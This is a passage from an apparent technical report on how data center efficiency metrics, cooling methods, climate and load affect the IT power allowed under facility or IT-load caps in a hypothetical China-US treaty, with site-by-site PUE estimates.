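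The original definition is stricter than electronics power because it also subtracts losses in the server's power supplies and voltage regulators. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with two servers, each of which uses 198 watts for its processors, memory and other components.

| | Cheap parts | Efficient parts |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory and other components | 198 W | 198 W |
| Power supply losses | 58 W | 18 W |
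| Voltage regulator losses | 56 W | 38 W |
| Fans | 18 W | 12 W |
| Whole server | 330 W | 266 W |

A data center with 10,000 of the cheaper servers and 2 MW of overhead has a PUE of 1.6. Replacing them with the efficient servers lowers total power from 5.3 to 4.7 MW and improves TUE from 2.67 to 2.33, but raises PUE to 1.74. Under an IT-load cap of 3.3 MW, the operator could run 12,400 of the efficient servers instead of 10,000 of the cheaper ones. Only 6 of the 64 watts saved per server come from the fans, so a cap on electronics power would preserve most of this advantage. Modern power supplies waste less than the cheap ones in the example, so operators have less to gain from such a replacement.

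TUE is hard to measure. The paper's test case was Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In January 2011 its cabinets drew 5,260 kW on average, and their power supplies delivered 4,210 kW. Jaguar had no sensors past the power supplies, and vendors often treat the efficiency of the remaining converters as proprietary, so Patterson and colleagues assumed 84%, based on public information about other supercomputers. This gave an ITUE of 1.49 and, with the building's PUE of 1.25, a TUE of 1.86. The TUE would have been 1.95 if they had assumed 80%, and 1.77 if they had assumed 88%.

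An uncertainty of that size would move the computed power of the components by about 50 MW under a 1,000 MW cap, though it may be acceptable in an engineering study. Subtracting only fan power is simpler, since many servers report their fan speeds and an inspector could measure fan power on a sample of servers.

### Modeled and measured savings

Vertiv, which makes cooling equipment, and Nvidia did what Vertiv calls the first major analysis of how liquid cooling affects a data center's PUE. They calculated results for a 50-rack site in Baltimore, starting with full air cooling and moving more of the heat to cold plates in three steps. Vertiv's *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* gives the power figures for the earlier cases. The values for the last case can be calculated from the percentages Vertiv published.

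| Share of heat removed by liquid | 0% | 61.4% | 74.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 2,563 kW | 2,403 kW | 2,301 kW |
| IT load | 1,860 kW | 1,791 kW | 1,726 kW |
| Server fans | 168 kW | 99 kW | 34 kW |
| Electronics power | 1,692 kW | 1,692 kW | 1,692 kW |
| PUE | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| Facility power ÷ electronics power | 1.51 | 1.42 | 1.36 |

(Vertiv gives the last two PUEs as 1.35 and 1.34.)

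Facility power fell by 10.2%, while PUE fell by only about 3%. Vertiv concludes that designers should compare air and liquid cooling using TUE, which it calls "total usage effectiveness". Based on its power figures, Vertiv's version subtracts only fan power, so the denominator equals electronics power. Vertiv reports that TUE improved by 15.5%, but a drop from 1.51 to 1.36 is a 10% improvement. The reported percentage is probably the 0.15 drop in the ratio itself.

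With these figures, the liquid-cooled site gets 11% more power for its electronics than the air-cooled site under a facility cap and 8% more under an IT-load cap. Capping IT load instead of facility power therefore removes less than a third of liquid cooling's advantage. That advantage is smaller than in the worked example because fans use 9% of the air-cooled IT load in Vertiv's model, compared with 15% in the example.

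Some of the saving came from changes other than the cold plates. The air-cooled baseline used water at 7.2 °C, while the final case used water at 25 °C and warmer room air. An air-cooled site could probably raise its water temperature somewhat too, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of liquid cooling. Both companies also had products to sell. The racks in the model each have an IT load of about 37 kW, far below the 120 kW or more of current racks, which operators can't realistically cool with air.

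Latif and colleagues measured an average power draw of 6.2 kW for an air-cooled server and 5.2 kW for a liquid-cooled one, 16% less. The difference ranged from 1 to 1.5 kW across their training runs. Under a 100 MW cap on IT load, an operator could run 16,100 of the air-cooled servers or 19,200 of the liquid-cooled ones, 19% more.

The fans can't be the only cause, since the liquid-cooled server still had four, compared with eight in the air-cooled one. Cooler chips leak less current, which saves some power. The air-cooled server also had a 64-core processor, while the liquid-cooled server had a 48-core one. The measurement covered power only at the server, so it left out pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building. The lead author works at Johnson Controls, which sells cooling systems, though other members of the team came from universities and national laboratories.

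In a two-hour stress test, the liquid-cooled accelerators also computed 17% faster, at 54 trillion operations per second compared with 46 trillion. This gap may not apply to AI training, which seldom needs the high-precision arithmetic used in the test. In the training runs, the liquid-cooled server took about as long as the air-cooled one or somewhat less. Ordinary variation between chips could also explain part of the gap, since there was only one server of each kind. If the gap did hold in general, cooling would also change the amount of computing per watt, and no choice of metering boundary could correct for that.

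Neither study measured a whole AI data center over a year. Together they suggest that liquid cooling allows roughly 8–19% more servers or electronics under an IT-load cap. The higher figure is based on a single pair of machines.

### Liquid cooling in China and the United States

Operators in both countries are moving to liquid cooling because air can no longer adequately cool their racks. 金融界's *液冷成为AI算力时代刚需底座，从0-1迈入1-N导入期* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm TrendForce that liquid cooling had a 14% share in AI data centers in 2024 and 33% in 2025, with 40% expected for 2026. Those figures don't separate the two countries.

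Estimates of the liquid-cooled share of servers in China differ. In August 2026, a brokerage note in 金融界 put the share at 28%, up from 12% in 2025, and said that liquid cooling was standard in all of the more than 40 AI computing centers built in the first quarter of 2026. In December, 中金在线's *液冷行业：国内液冷服务器渗透率突破20%* (2026) gave the share only as above 20%. New AI sites can be almost entirely liquid-cooled while the national share stays low, because ordinary servers and older halls are still air-cooled.

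The consultancy CCID estimates that more than 80% of China's existing air-cooled data centers could switch to liquid cooling, according to China Daily's *AI turns to liquid cooling as sector heating up* (2026). A country with many air-cooled AI servers could therefore, by converting them, raise its electronics power for years without exceeding either type of cap.

In the United States, a site's equipment is the best indication of how it is cooled. Nvidia builds GB200 and GB300 racks, such as those at Fairwater, only with liquid cooling, so any large American site that uses them removes most of its heat with liquid. Many H100 servers, from the previous generation, use air cooling. Old and new sites within each country therefore probably differ more than the countries' newest sites differ from each other.

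China approved its first national standard for liquid cooling in data centers, GB/T 48023-2026, on July 30, 2026. An announcement by the country's market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, *关于批准发布《船用外螺纹青铜截止阀》等323项推荐性国家标准和7项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026), lists it as a specification for cold-plate systems that takes effect on February 1, 2027. It is a recommended standard, so a treaty would have to make it binding on operators. According to a brokerage summary in 第一财经's *中信建投：当前行业处于三重共振放量期 继续看好液冷板块配置价值* (2026), it unifies technical requirements and test methods for cold plates, coolant distribution units and other core parts. 中金在线 reports that separate standards for liquid-cooled racks and server components follow in March and April 2027.

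If the tests include the pumps' electricity use, inspectors could use the results to set an agreed pump deduction for each model instead of relying on the operator. American equipment would need an equivalent test. The standard covers only cold plates, which hold more than 85% of the market according to 陶. 陶 also reports that widespread use of immersion may be about three years away. Guizhou province's first immersion project, which opened in August 2026, consists of only four cabinets in a shipping container (*Guizhou unveils first liquid-cooled computing cabin*, 2026).

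The main exception is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators with phase-change immersion cooling. Sugon is a Chinese supercomputer maker whose subsidiary led the drafting of the cold-plate standard. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, describes a visit for the state-run Global Times in late August, when the cluster had been running for more than a month. The hall covers only about 2,000 square meters, and staff said that almost all its electricity goes into computing. Li contrasts this with American campuses that rely on vast air-cooled halls. That description may fit older sites, but it doesn't fit Fairwater. SemiAnalysis also puts PUE at around 1.1 for Google and Meta, and around 1.15 for Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

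陶 gives the Sugon 8000 a PUE of 1.04 or lower and compares it with an industry norm of 1.8, which is far above the figures for those American companies. The cluster is too new for the 1.04 to be a twelve-month PUE. The figure is also suspiciously low for a whole facility. In the earlier 1,000 MW example, the assumed transformer and UPS losses alone equal about 4% of the IT load, which would leave nothing for pumps, outdoor coolers or lighting. Sugon may have a more efficient electrical system or do without a UPS for most of its equipment, or the figure may cover only the cooling.

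A drafter would need to know whether the PUE of 1.04 includes electrical losses, because that changes the result of a facility cap. If it does, the 130 MW cap in the worked example would leave 125 MW for electronics at the immersion-cooled site, assuming that the immersed servers have no fans or pumps of their own, compared with 85 MW at the air-cooled site. If the 1.04 omitted electrical losses of 4%, the true ratio would be 1.08 and the electronics would get 120 MW. Under the IT-load cap of 100 MW, the immersion-cooled site would get 100 MW for electronics in both cases, still 18% more than the air-cooled site.

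## How climate, season and load change the ratio

The ratio of facility power to IT load changes from hour to hour, even with the same equipment. Hot or humid weather raises it because cooling takes more electricity, and a half-used site has a higher ratio than a full one. A drafter who uses a single annual PUE can therefore misjudge how much IT load a facility cap allows, especially on summer afternoons.

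### Chillers and outdoor temperature

The larger the temperature gap between the cooled water and the outdoor air, the harder a chiller's compressor has to work for each unit of heat. Engineers describe this with the coefficient of performance, the amount of heat a chiller removes per unit of electricity:

chiller electricity = heat removed ÷ coefficient of performance

An example from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, 2024) uses a cooling load of one "ton", an industry unit equal to about 3.5 kW of heat. Removing that much heat all year with a coefficient of performance of 3 takes 10,270 kWh of electricity.

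Under the laws of thermodynamics, the coefficient can be no higher than the cold side's temperature in kelvins divided by the temperature difference between the two sides. The following example assumes that a chiller supplies water at 20 °C (293 K), releases heat at 10 °C above the outdoor temperature and reaches 40% of that limit.

| | Outdoor air at 25 °C | Outdoor air at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature gap | 15 °C | 30 °C |
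| Theoretical limit of the coefficient | 19.5 | 9.8 |
| Assumed coefficient | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Electricity to remove 100 MW of heat | 12.8 MW | 25.6 MW |

The chillers use twice as much electricity on the hotter day. If the rest of the overhead equals 6% of the IT load, the ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.32. A facility cap of 1,000 MW would then allow 842 MW of IT load on the mild day and 760 MW on the hot one.

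### Free cooling and the wet-bulb limit

Free cooling needs no compressor, but it works only while the outdoor air is cool enough. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring liquid to within about 5 °C of the air temperature. If the servers accept liquid at 45 °C, the dry cooler can do all the cooling until the air reaches about 40 °C.

Many sites can't use such warm water because the same loop also serves air-cooled equipment. Weller and Nichols (2026), in *Sustainable Data Centers*, modeled Texas sites where liquid removes 80% of the heat and air removes 20%. The shared loop has to supply water at 24 °C. By Masanet's rule, a dry cooler could cool the water to that temperature on its own only when the outdoor air is below 19 °C, and Houston is warmer than that for most of the year.

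Evaporation extends free cooling because evaporating water absorbs heat. It can cool water below the air temperature, but never below the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on humidity. Air at 40 °C and 20% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 23 °C, compared with about 28 °C for air at 35 °C and 60% humidity. A cooling tower can therefore produce colder water in the hotter, drier air. Weller and Nichols chose Houston and El Paso for this contrast because El Paso has higher peak temperatures but much drier air.

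Free cooling can eliminate most of a year's cooling energy and still leave high peak power demand. In NREL's example, a system that uses outside air and evaporation whenever possible needs 538 kWh a year instead of 10,270, a saving of 95%, but its compressor still has to run in 51 hours of the year. Those hours add little to the energy counted under an annual cap, but under a cap in megawatts they may limit how much equipment the operator can run.

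### Estimates of PUE by place and cooling system

Few operators publish hourly data, so most estimates of the climate effect come from simulation. Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet developed a method that combines the physics of the cooling equipment with ranges for how well operators run it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) applied it to 18 combinations of facility type and cooling system. For each combination, the report ran 50 sampled sets of operating conditions through a year of typical hourly weather from each of 965 American weather stations.

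PUE varied with the cooling system, but it varied more with the type of facility, partly because the researchers assumed a UPS efficiency of 77–85% for small sites and 90–99% for AI sites and those of the largest cloud companies. A UPS with an efficiency of 80% raises PUE to at least 1.25 before counting any cooling. The researchers also warn that their simulations assume the equipment runs as designed, which "is rarely the case".

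*The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads* (Lei, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight cooling systems in 19 climate zones worldwide. Within each system, hot or humid climates and poor operation raised PUE. Chillers that release heat directly to the air generally had higher PUEs than those with cooling towers. But the ranges for different systems overlapped, so a well-run site in a hot climate could match a badly run one somewhere cooler.

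Those eight systems all cool servers with air. The most useful estimates for AI sites come from *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026), which simulates cold-plate cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones, with water entering the racks at 20 to 50 °C. PUE ranged from 1.074 to 1.182 with evaporative coolers and from 1.071 to 1.191 with dry coolers. With dry coolers, a 1,000 MW facility cap would therefore allow between 840 and 934 MW of IT load, a difference of 11%.

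Much of that range comes from the water temperature, which the operator chooses within the servers' limits. Zhang and colleagues found that evaporative coolers could provide free cooling in every climate zone if the racks accepted water at 33 °C, while dry coolers needed 49 °C. Of the 57 cities, only Abu Dhabi required one degree more in each case. At 45 °C, dry coolers could provide free cooling on 77% of the world's land area. "Free cooling" here means cooling without chillers for at least 99.5% of the hours in a year, so a site could still need its chillers for up to 44 hours.

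Warmer water also makes servers draw more power, because hotter chips leak more current, and PUE doesn't reveal this increase. In the simulations with evaporative coolers, servers and cooling together used the least energy with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, PUE kept improving while total energy use rose. An operator under a facility cap would want the temperature that minimizes total energy use. Under an IT-load cap, colder water is better, just as colder room air is.

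National and global averages are much higher than these simulated values because they include older and smaller sites. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the Berkeley estimates and gave a separate average for AI sites. The global figure in the table is an International Energy Agency estimate from IIR's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*.

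| Estimate | Sites covered | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | US sites with AI equipment, 2024 | 1.145 |
| Smith and colleagues | US sites with AI equipment, 2030 | 1.136 |
| Smith and colleagues | all US data centers, 2024 | 1.45 |
| Smith and colleagues | all US data centers, 2030 | 1.36 |
| IIR | world average | 1.41 |

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of total electricity in efficient large cloud data centers and over 30% in less efficient company-owned ones. Under a 1,000 MW facility cap, cooling would take about 70 MW in the first case and more than 300 MW in the second. Someone drafting a cap who used a national average for new AI sites would therefore greatly overestimate their overhead.

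### Why an American survey found no climate effect

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Energy Star rating for data center energy efficiency does not adjust for climate, because the agency found no statistically significant relationship between PUE and heating or cooling degree days, which measure how cold or hot a place is over a year. To develop the rating, the agency surveyed operators and looked for the factors that best explained PUE. The final analysis covered 61 stand-alone data centers with PUEs from 1.36 to 3.60 (ENERGY STAR, 2018).

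EPA attributed this result to the heat from the IT equipment, which is far greater than the heat that enters through the walls and roof. That explains why the weather hardly affects the amount of heat to be removed, but not why it would hardly affect the electricity needed to remove it, since a chiller's coefficient of performance falls as the outdoor air warms.

A better explanation is that the survey covered few sites and they differed widely. In reply to critics, EPA accepted that climate can affect energy use but said that other factors, such as management and the amount of IT energy, cause more of the variation. PUEs in the survey varied by more than 2.2, while those in Zhang and colleagues' simulations of liquid cooling varied by about 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would be very hard to detect among 61 sites with such different equipment. Some sites may also have lacked free cooling and so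 benefited less from a cool climate. *Energy in Data Centers*, published in the trade magazine Engineered Systems, did find a clear effect of climate zone in measured data.

The survey also covered older and smaller data centers than modern AI sites. EPA released the rating in 2010, and the largest data center in the sample had an average IT load of less than 8 MW. Modern AI sites have removed much of the waste that obscured the effect of climate. At a site with a PUE of 1.08, hot weather that raises the PUE by 0.08 doubles the overhead. The survey is good evidence that climate is a poor predictor of PUE across a mixed group of old data centers, but weak evidence against a climate effect at a new one.

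### Annual and peak ratios

Backhus and Kono note in *Incremental Change Detection Method For Data Center Power Efficiency Metrics* that published PUEs are mostly annual figures because outdoor temperature makes shorter readings fluctuate. Annual figures suit an annual energy cap, but not a cap that applies at every moment.

If the law limits facility power to an average of 1,000 MW over the year, a site with an annual PUE of 1.15 can average 1,000 ÷ 1.15 = 870 MW of IT load. If its PUE peaks at 1.40 in the hottest hour, the site would draw 1,218 MW in that hour at the same IT load, which the annual limit permits. If the law instead limits facility power to 1,000 MW at every moment, the site can run only 1,000 ÷ 1.40 = 714 MW of IT load in that hour.

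Efficient sites show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) simulates a liquid-cooled AI site without evaporative cooling in Virginia and in Texas. The annual PUE was below 1.05 in both places, but the hourly ratio often exceeded 1.15 in the hottest periods. High ratios typically lasted 5–12 hours a day over several months. Under a whole-facility cap of 1,000 MW, the IT load would have to fall from over 950 MW at the average ratio to under 870 MW in those hours.

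### Throttling and cold storage

An operator under a momentary cap can limit its equipment to what the site can power in the hottest hour. Ren and colleagues call this a common strategy, but it leaves part of the site's power unused for most of the year. In the example with a peak PUE of 1.40, the site would run 714 MW of IT load all year and draw about 821 MW on average.

The operator can instead install more IT equipment and slow the chips or postpone work in hot weather. Suppose the operator installs 870 MW, the ratio averages 1.30 during 720 hot hours a year, and it stays at or below 1.15 the rest of the time. During the hot hours, the site can run an average IT load of about 769 MW. The loss is roughly 101 MW × 720 hours = 73,000 MWh, or 1% of the IT energy the site could otherwise use in a year.

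| Cap on facility power | Equipment installed | IT load in the hottest hour | Average IT load over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW annual average | 870 MW | 870 MW | 870 MW |
| 1,000 MW at every moment | 714 MW | 714 MW | 714 MW |
| 1,000 MW at every moment, with throttling | 870 MW | 714 MW | about 862 MW |

A drafter who divides the cap by the peak PUE would therefore underestimate the site's annual computing by a sixth. Throttling suits training, which can slow down for an afternoon, better than services whose users are waiting for answers. Ren and colleagues also point out that a company that rents out data center space usually doesn't control its customers' servers and can't coordinate a slowdown across them.

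With cold storage, chillers make extra cold water at night, when the air is cooler, and the site uses it during the hottest hours so the chillers can run less. This allows a larger IT load under a cap on the facility's momentary power, even though the IT equipment is unchanged and annual electricity use may not fall.

The tanks would have to be enormous to remove the whole peak in the example. At 870 MW of IT load and a ratio of 1.40, the site exceeds its cap by 218 MW. With the coefficient of 3.9 from the 40 °C example, saving that much electricity means replacing 850 MW of cooling. Over eight hours, this takes about 585,000 cubic meters of water that warms by 10 °C, enough to fill about 230 Olympic swimming pools. If the peak ratio were 1.20, the tanks would need a fifth of that volume.

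Batteries can also cover some of the peak by charging at night and discharging in the afternoon. But Ren and colleagues argue that hot regions have too few cool hours to recharge them for long peaks, that extra batteries are expensive, and that using the backup batteries would make the site less reliable. They see batteries as a way to cover the short peaks that remain after other measures.

### Partial load

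Some overhead hardly changes with the IT load. Transformers lose some power whenever they are on, and lights and security systems run regardless of what the servers do. When the IT load drops, this fixed overhead adds more to the ratio.

Suppose a site has 5 MW of fixed overhead plus variable overhead equal to 10% of its IT load:

PUE = 1 + 0.10 + 5 MW ÷ IT load

When the IT load falls from 100 MW to 50 MW, the overhead falls only from 15 MW to 10 MW, so the PUE rises from 1.15 to 1.20. Fans partly offset this rise because their power falls with roughly the cube of their speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed and use a quarter of the power, so a lightly loaded site can cool itself quite efficiently by running all its fans at low speed.

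Load affects an AI site's PUE because training keeps servers busier than serving users does. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers are 80% utilized on average, while servers that answer users' requests reach only about 20% by 2030, since operators must install enough for the busiest hours. Idle AI servers in their model draw 20% of their rated power. If busy servers draw their full rated power, a site with 100 MW of servers would average 84 MW when training and 36 MW when serving users. With the overhead in the example, the PUE would be 1.16 for training and 1.24 for serving users.

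An inspector who relies on a PUE from a quiet period could underestimate how much IT load a site can run. If the site has a facility cap of 115 MW and a PUE of 1.24 at low load, dividing the cap by the PUE gives 93 MW of IT load. But PUE falls as load rises, and the site can actually run 100 MW. The same error would arise at a new site that has installed only some of its racks. To estimate the maximum IT load, the inspector needs the PUE at full load, or separate figures for the fixed and variable overhead.

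### Using water to save electricity

Evaporative cooling saves electricity by using water, which a power cap doesn't limit. Ren and colleagues cite a technology company's figures for a Central European climate, where peak PUE is 1.35 with an optimized dry system that needs chillers in hot weather and 1.10 with evaporative cooling. Under a momentary facility cap of 1,000 MW, the lower PUE raises the possible IT load from 741 to 909 MW, or 23%. They also compare one company's Nevada campuses. The dry-cooled site in Storey County had sharper summer peaks in PUE than the evaporatively cooled one in Henderson, even though Henderson is much hotter.

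Evaporative cooling has a smaller advantage over a whole year. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, dry cooling had the lower annual PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature. The evaporative coolers' spray pumps ran continuously, using electricity even when dry air would have been enough. Lei and colleagues also found that some systems that combine outside air with evaporation use little water or electricity. The tradeoff between the two is therefore strongest in hot weather, when a cap in megawatts is most likely to bind. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) says evaporative cooling usually cuts peak summer cooling power by 25–35%, but uses water on the hottest days, when local supplies are under the most strain.

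Zhang and colleagues estimate that coolers use a median of 1.2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy if they use water whenever the air is above 1 °C. At a site with 870 MW of IT load, that is 25 million liters a day. But an operator who wants only to lower the peak can save the water for hot weather. When the simulated coolers used water only above 30 °C, the median fell by 98%, to 0.026 liters per kilowatt-hour.

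The electricity saved by evaporating a liter of water depends on what equipment the evaporation replaces. Evaporating a liter absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat. A chiller with a coefficient of performance of 3.9 would need 0.17 kWh of electricity to remove that heat, so replacing the chiller takes about 6 liters per kilowatt-hour saved, before counting the electricity used by the cooling tower's fans and pumps. Where a dry cooler could provide enough cooling without a chiller, evaporation saves only fan power, so each liter saves much less electricity. Mokkapati and Das (2026) modeled coolers that mist the incoming air in twelve American cities in *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* The mist cut the coolers' electricity use by a median of 30.5%, but took roughly 30 to 210 liters per kilowatt-hour saved.

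Mokkapati works for a company that makes cooling equipment, and the two authors chose cities where misting works well. Their figures also exclude the chillers and the rest of the site. Still, they found that dry coolers in Phoenix and Las Vegas couldn't bring the liquid down to the target of about 42 °C in the hottest conditions. That limit matters to a drafter because a site there would need evaporation, chillers or servers that accept warmer liquid.

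Access to water can also change after a site opens. Mokkapati and Das report that southern Nevada has restricted evaporative cooling in new data centers, and Ren and colleagues warn that droughts can interrupt supplies even where water used to be plentiful. If a site under a facility cap lost its water in a hot summer, the operator would have to reduce the IT load to leave enough power for the chillers. Under an IT-load cap, the operator could keep the IT load unchanged and draw more electricity, if the site had enough chillers and a large enough grid connection.

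## Equal facility caps at Chinese and American sites

Suppose a treaty capped every large AI data center in China and the United States at 1,000 MW of facility power. Dividing the cap by a site's PUE gives the IT load it could run, but the PUE is harder to find. For the biggest American campuses, outsiders must rely on company-wide averages and assumptions. Most Chinese PUE figures are official limits, targets or numbers from the state press.

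The first calculations assume a cap on average power over the year, because peak ratios are even harder to find than annual ones.

### Nine sites under one cap

Three of the four Chinese sites belong to "East Data, West Computing", a national program that steers new data centers toward eight hub regions. Horinger is near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, Zhangbei is in the Zhangjiakou cluster northwest of Beijing, and Gui'an is in the southwestern province of Guizhou. The fourth site, Suzhou, is near Shanghai and represents the eastern cities.

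Among the American sites, Memphis has SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Abilene, Texas, has the Stargate campus, where OpenAI uses computing hardware that Oracle owns. Amazon built a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has Microsoft's northern Fairwater site. Phoenix represents a desert location rather than a particular campus.

Much of the public information about these campuses comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centers through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 1.4 for other owners, unless the group has better evidence about a site.

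| Site | Climate and cooling | PUE | Basis of the PUE | IT load under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | about 6 °C on average; mostly evaporative cooling | 1.2–1.3 | typical of new hub sites | 769–833 MW |
| Zhangbei | cold winters, mild summers; cooling varies by operator | 1.2–1.25 | official limit and local target | 800–833 MW |
| Gui'an | mild and humid; cooling varies by operator | 1.2–1.3 | typical of new hub sites | 769–833 MW |
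| Suzhou | hot, humid summers; liquid cooling | below 1.25 | reported for one data center | above 800 MW |
| Memphis | hot, humid summers | 1.2–1.4 | assumed | 714–833 MW |
| Abilene | hot summers; air-cooled chillers | 1.2–1.4 | assumed | 714–833 MW |
| New Carlisle | cold winters, warm summers | 1.15–1.2 | company average and assumed peak | 833–870 MW |
| Mount Pleasant | cold winters, warm summers; air-cooled condensers | 1.15–1.2 | company average and assumed peak | 833–870 MW |
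| Phoenix | very hot and dry; chillers, evaporation or unusually warm liquid | 1.2–1.4 | assumed | 714–833 MW |

No PUE in these rows is known to have been metered at the site over twelve months. The Suzhou figure comes closest. 中国信通院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) reports that liquid cooling cut cooling energy at China Mobile's Suzhou center by 50–60% and brought its PUE below 1.25.

The PUE range of 1.2 to 1.3 for Horinger and Gui'an comes from a single remark by an industry researcher, quoted in *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (赖奇春 and 黄鑫, 2026), an article in the state-run Economic Daily. The researcher says new data centers at the eight hubs generally fall in that range, so it would apply equally to Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The 1.25 for Zhangbei is a target for the whole Zhangjiakou cluster. *东数西算八大枢纽节点对比* (中华网, 2026) repeats that target but gives no measured result.

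Horinger is probably near the efficient end of its range. *China* (Judge, 2025), a briefing for the data center consultancy Uptime Institute, describes cooling systems there that use cold outside air as much as possible and supplement it with evaporation. But the area is extremely short of water, so operators could lose the water this efficiency depends on.

For New Carlisle and Mount Pleasant, the lower value is SemiAnalysis' company-wide estimate of 1.15 for Amazon and Microsoft, and the higher is Epoch's assumption for hyperscalers. The other American rows span Epoch's two assumptions. Their wide ranges reflect how little outsiders know about these sites and aren't evidence that American sites vary more than Chinese ones.

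The Chinese and American ranges overlap almost completely, so a negotiator from either country could pick a pair of sites as evidence that the cap favors the other side.

### China's official limits and averages

The government's 2024 action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set the national PUE limits. By the end of 2025, new and expanded large data centers had to reach 1.25 or lower, and projects in the hub regions could not exceed 1.2. The plan also set a target of below 1.5 for the national average. Its 2030 target for the average is an "internationally advanced level", with no number given.

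Local governments have continued to set their own PUE limits. Shanghai's energy plan for 2026–2030, issued in October 2026, limits new computing facilities to 1.2, according to 钛媒体's *上海：提升数据中心项目能效准入门槛，新建算力设施能源利用效率不超过1.2*. Beijing's plan for existing sites, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, sets a limit of 1.35, and sites above it have paid a higher electricity price since 2026. Judge gives looser national limits, 1.3 for new large sites and 1.25 for hubs, which don't match the text of the action plan.

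| Chinese figure | PUE | IT load under a 1,000 MW cap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for new hub projects, and for new sites in Shanghai | 1.2 | 833 MW |
| Limit for other new large sites | 1.25 | 800 MW |
| Average of 306 nationally recognized green sites | 1.25 | 800 MW |
| Average of ultra-large sites, end of 2025 | 1.34 | 746 MW |
| Limit for existing sites in Beijing | 1.35 | 741 MW |
| Average of all sites, June 2025 | 1.42 | 704 MW |
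| Older air-cooled sites | above 1.8 | below 556 MW |

The average for ultra-large sites comes from a National Data Administration report that CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarizes. 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports the industry ministry's figure for all sites. 赖奇春 and 黄鑫 give the average for green sites and the value for older air-cooled ones.

A drafter who took the hub limit of 1.2 as the actual ratio at China's big sites would overestimate their IT load. If their true average is 1.34, the overestimate is 87 MW per gigawatt of cap. The authorities apply the limits when they review a project's plans, before any electricity use can be metered, and many of today's ultra-large sites were built under earlier rules. Some sites are also partly empty, which raises their PUE; the action plan's goal for rack occupancy was only 60%.

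Chinese reporting on energy shares can instead lead readers to underestimate a modern site's IT load. 赖奇春 and 黄鑫 put IT equipment at 45–60% of a data center's energy use. That would mean a PUE between 1.67 and 2.2, well above the ministry's average, so the shares probably describe older air-cooled halls. Applying them to a modern site would give an IT load of 450–600 MW under the cap, instead of 750 MW or more.

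Beijing's price surcharge gives operators a financial reason to report a low PUE. A treaty could create the opposite incentive if inspectors calculated IT load from facility power and a reported PUE, because a high PUE would make the site appear to run less computing. Comparing the PUE an operator reports to its own government with the one it reports to inspectors would therefore be an easy check on both.

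### Reported values for individual Chinese sites

Some Chinese data centers report their own PUE, mostly in collections of model sites. China Unicom's Sanjiangyuan base in Qinghai, on the cold western plateau, had a PUE of 1.16 in 2023, according to the telecom volume of *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例*. Under the cap, it could run 862 MW of IT load. An AI computing center in Jiujiang, in much warmer Jiangxi province, reports a PUE of 1.25, according to an article published by the National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局), so it could run 800 MW.

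The same collection's volume on public institutions gives a PUE of 1.18 for a computing center in Xiong'an, south of Beijing. That figure covers only the winter of 2023, so it is an interim PUE under the international standard. The annual value is probably higher because free cooling works best in winter, so using 1.18 in a cap calculation would overestimate how much computing the site could sustain year-round.

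The lowest figures are for immersion cooling. 环球网 (2025) reports a PUE of 1.04 for a data center in Chongqing that submerges its servers in boiling coolant. 赖奇春 and 黄鑫 say the technology can reach the same value at a computing center in Hefei, and 1.04 is also the reported upper bound for the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou. Chongqing has long, hot, humid summers and Zhengzhou has cold winters, so metered values would probably differ at least a little. The repeated number looks more like a specification for the technology than readings from three sites.

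According to 赖奇春 and 黄鑫, the server maker Inspur brought a new AI facility's PUE below 1.1 with the help of solar panels, batteries and waste-heat recovery. Under the ISO/IEC standard, electricity from on-site solar panels counts toward the facility's total, and reusing heat doesn't reduce that total. If Inspur subtracted either, its figure isn't a PUE as the standard defines it, and the site would get less IT load than its figure suggests under a treaty that used the standard's definitions.

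All these sites are showcases. They demonstrate what Chinese operators can achieve, but not what a typical site does.

### American operators and the Uptime survey

Large American companies mostly publish fleet-wide averages for power usage effectiveness (PUE). Google's was 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and SemiAnalysis estimates 1.1 to 1.15 for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A 1,000 MW facility cap would allow 917 MW of IT load at a PUE of 1.09 and 870 MW at 1.15.

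Rented data centers are less efficient. Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis PUE figure of 1.35 for a typical one with H100 or GB200 accelerators, which would allow 741 MW of IT load. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an Amazon-funded 2026 study of the twenty largest operators, suggests that a company that owns both the servers and the building does better because it can design them together, for instance by choosing servers that tolerate warmer air. A landlord has to provide cooling that suits every tenant.

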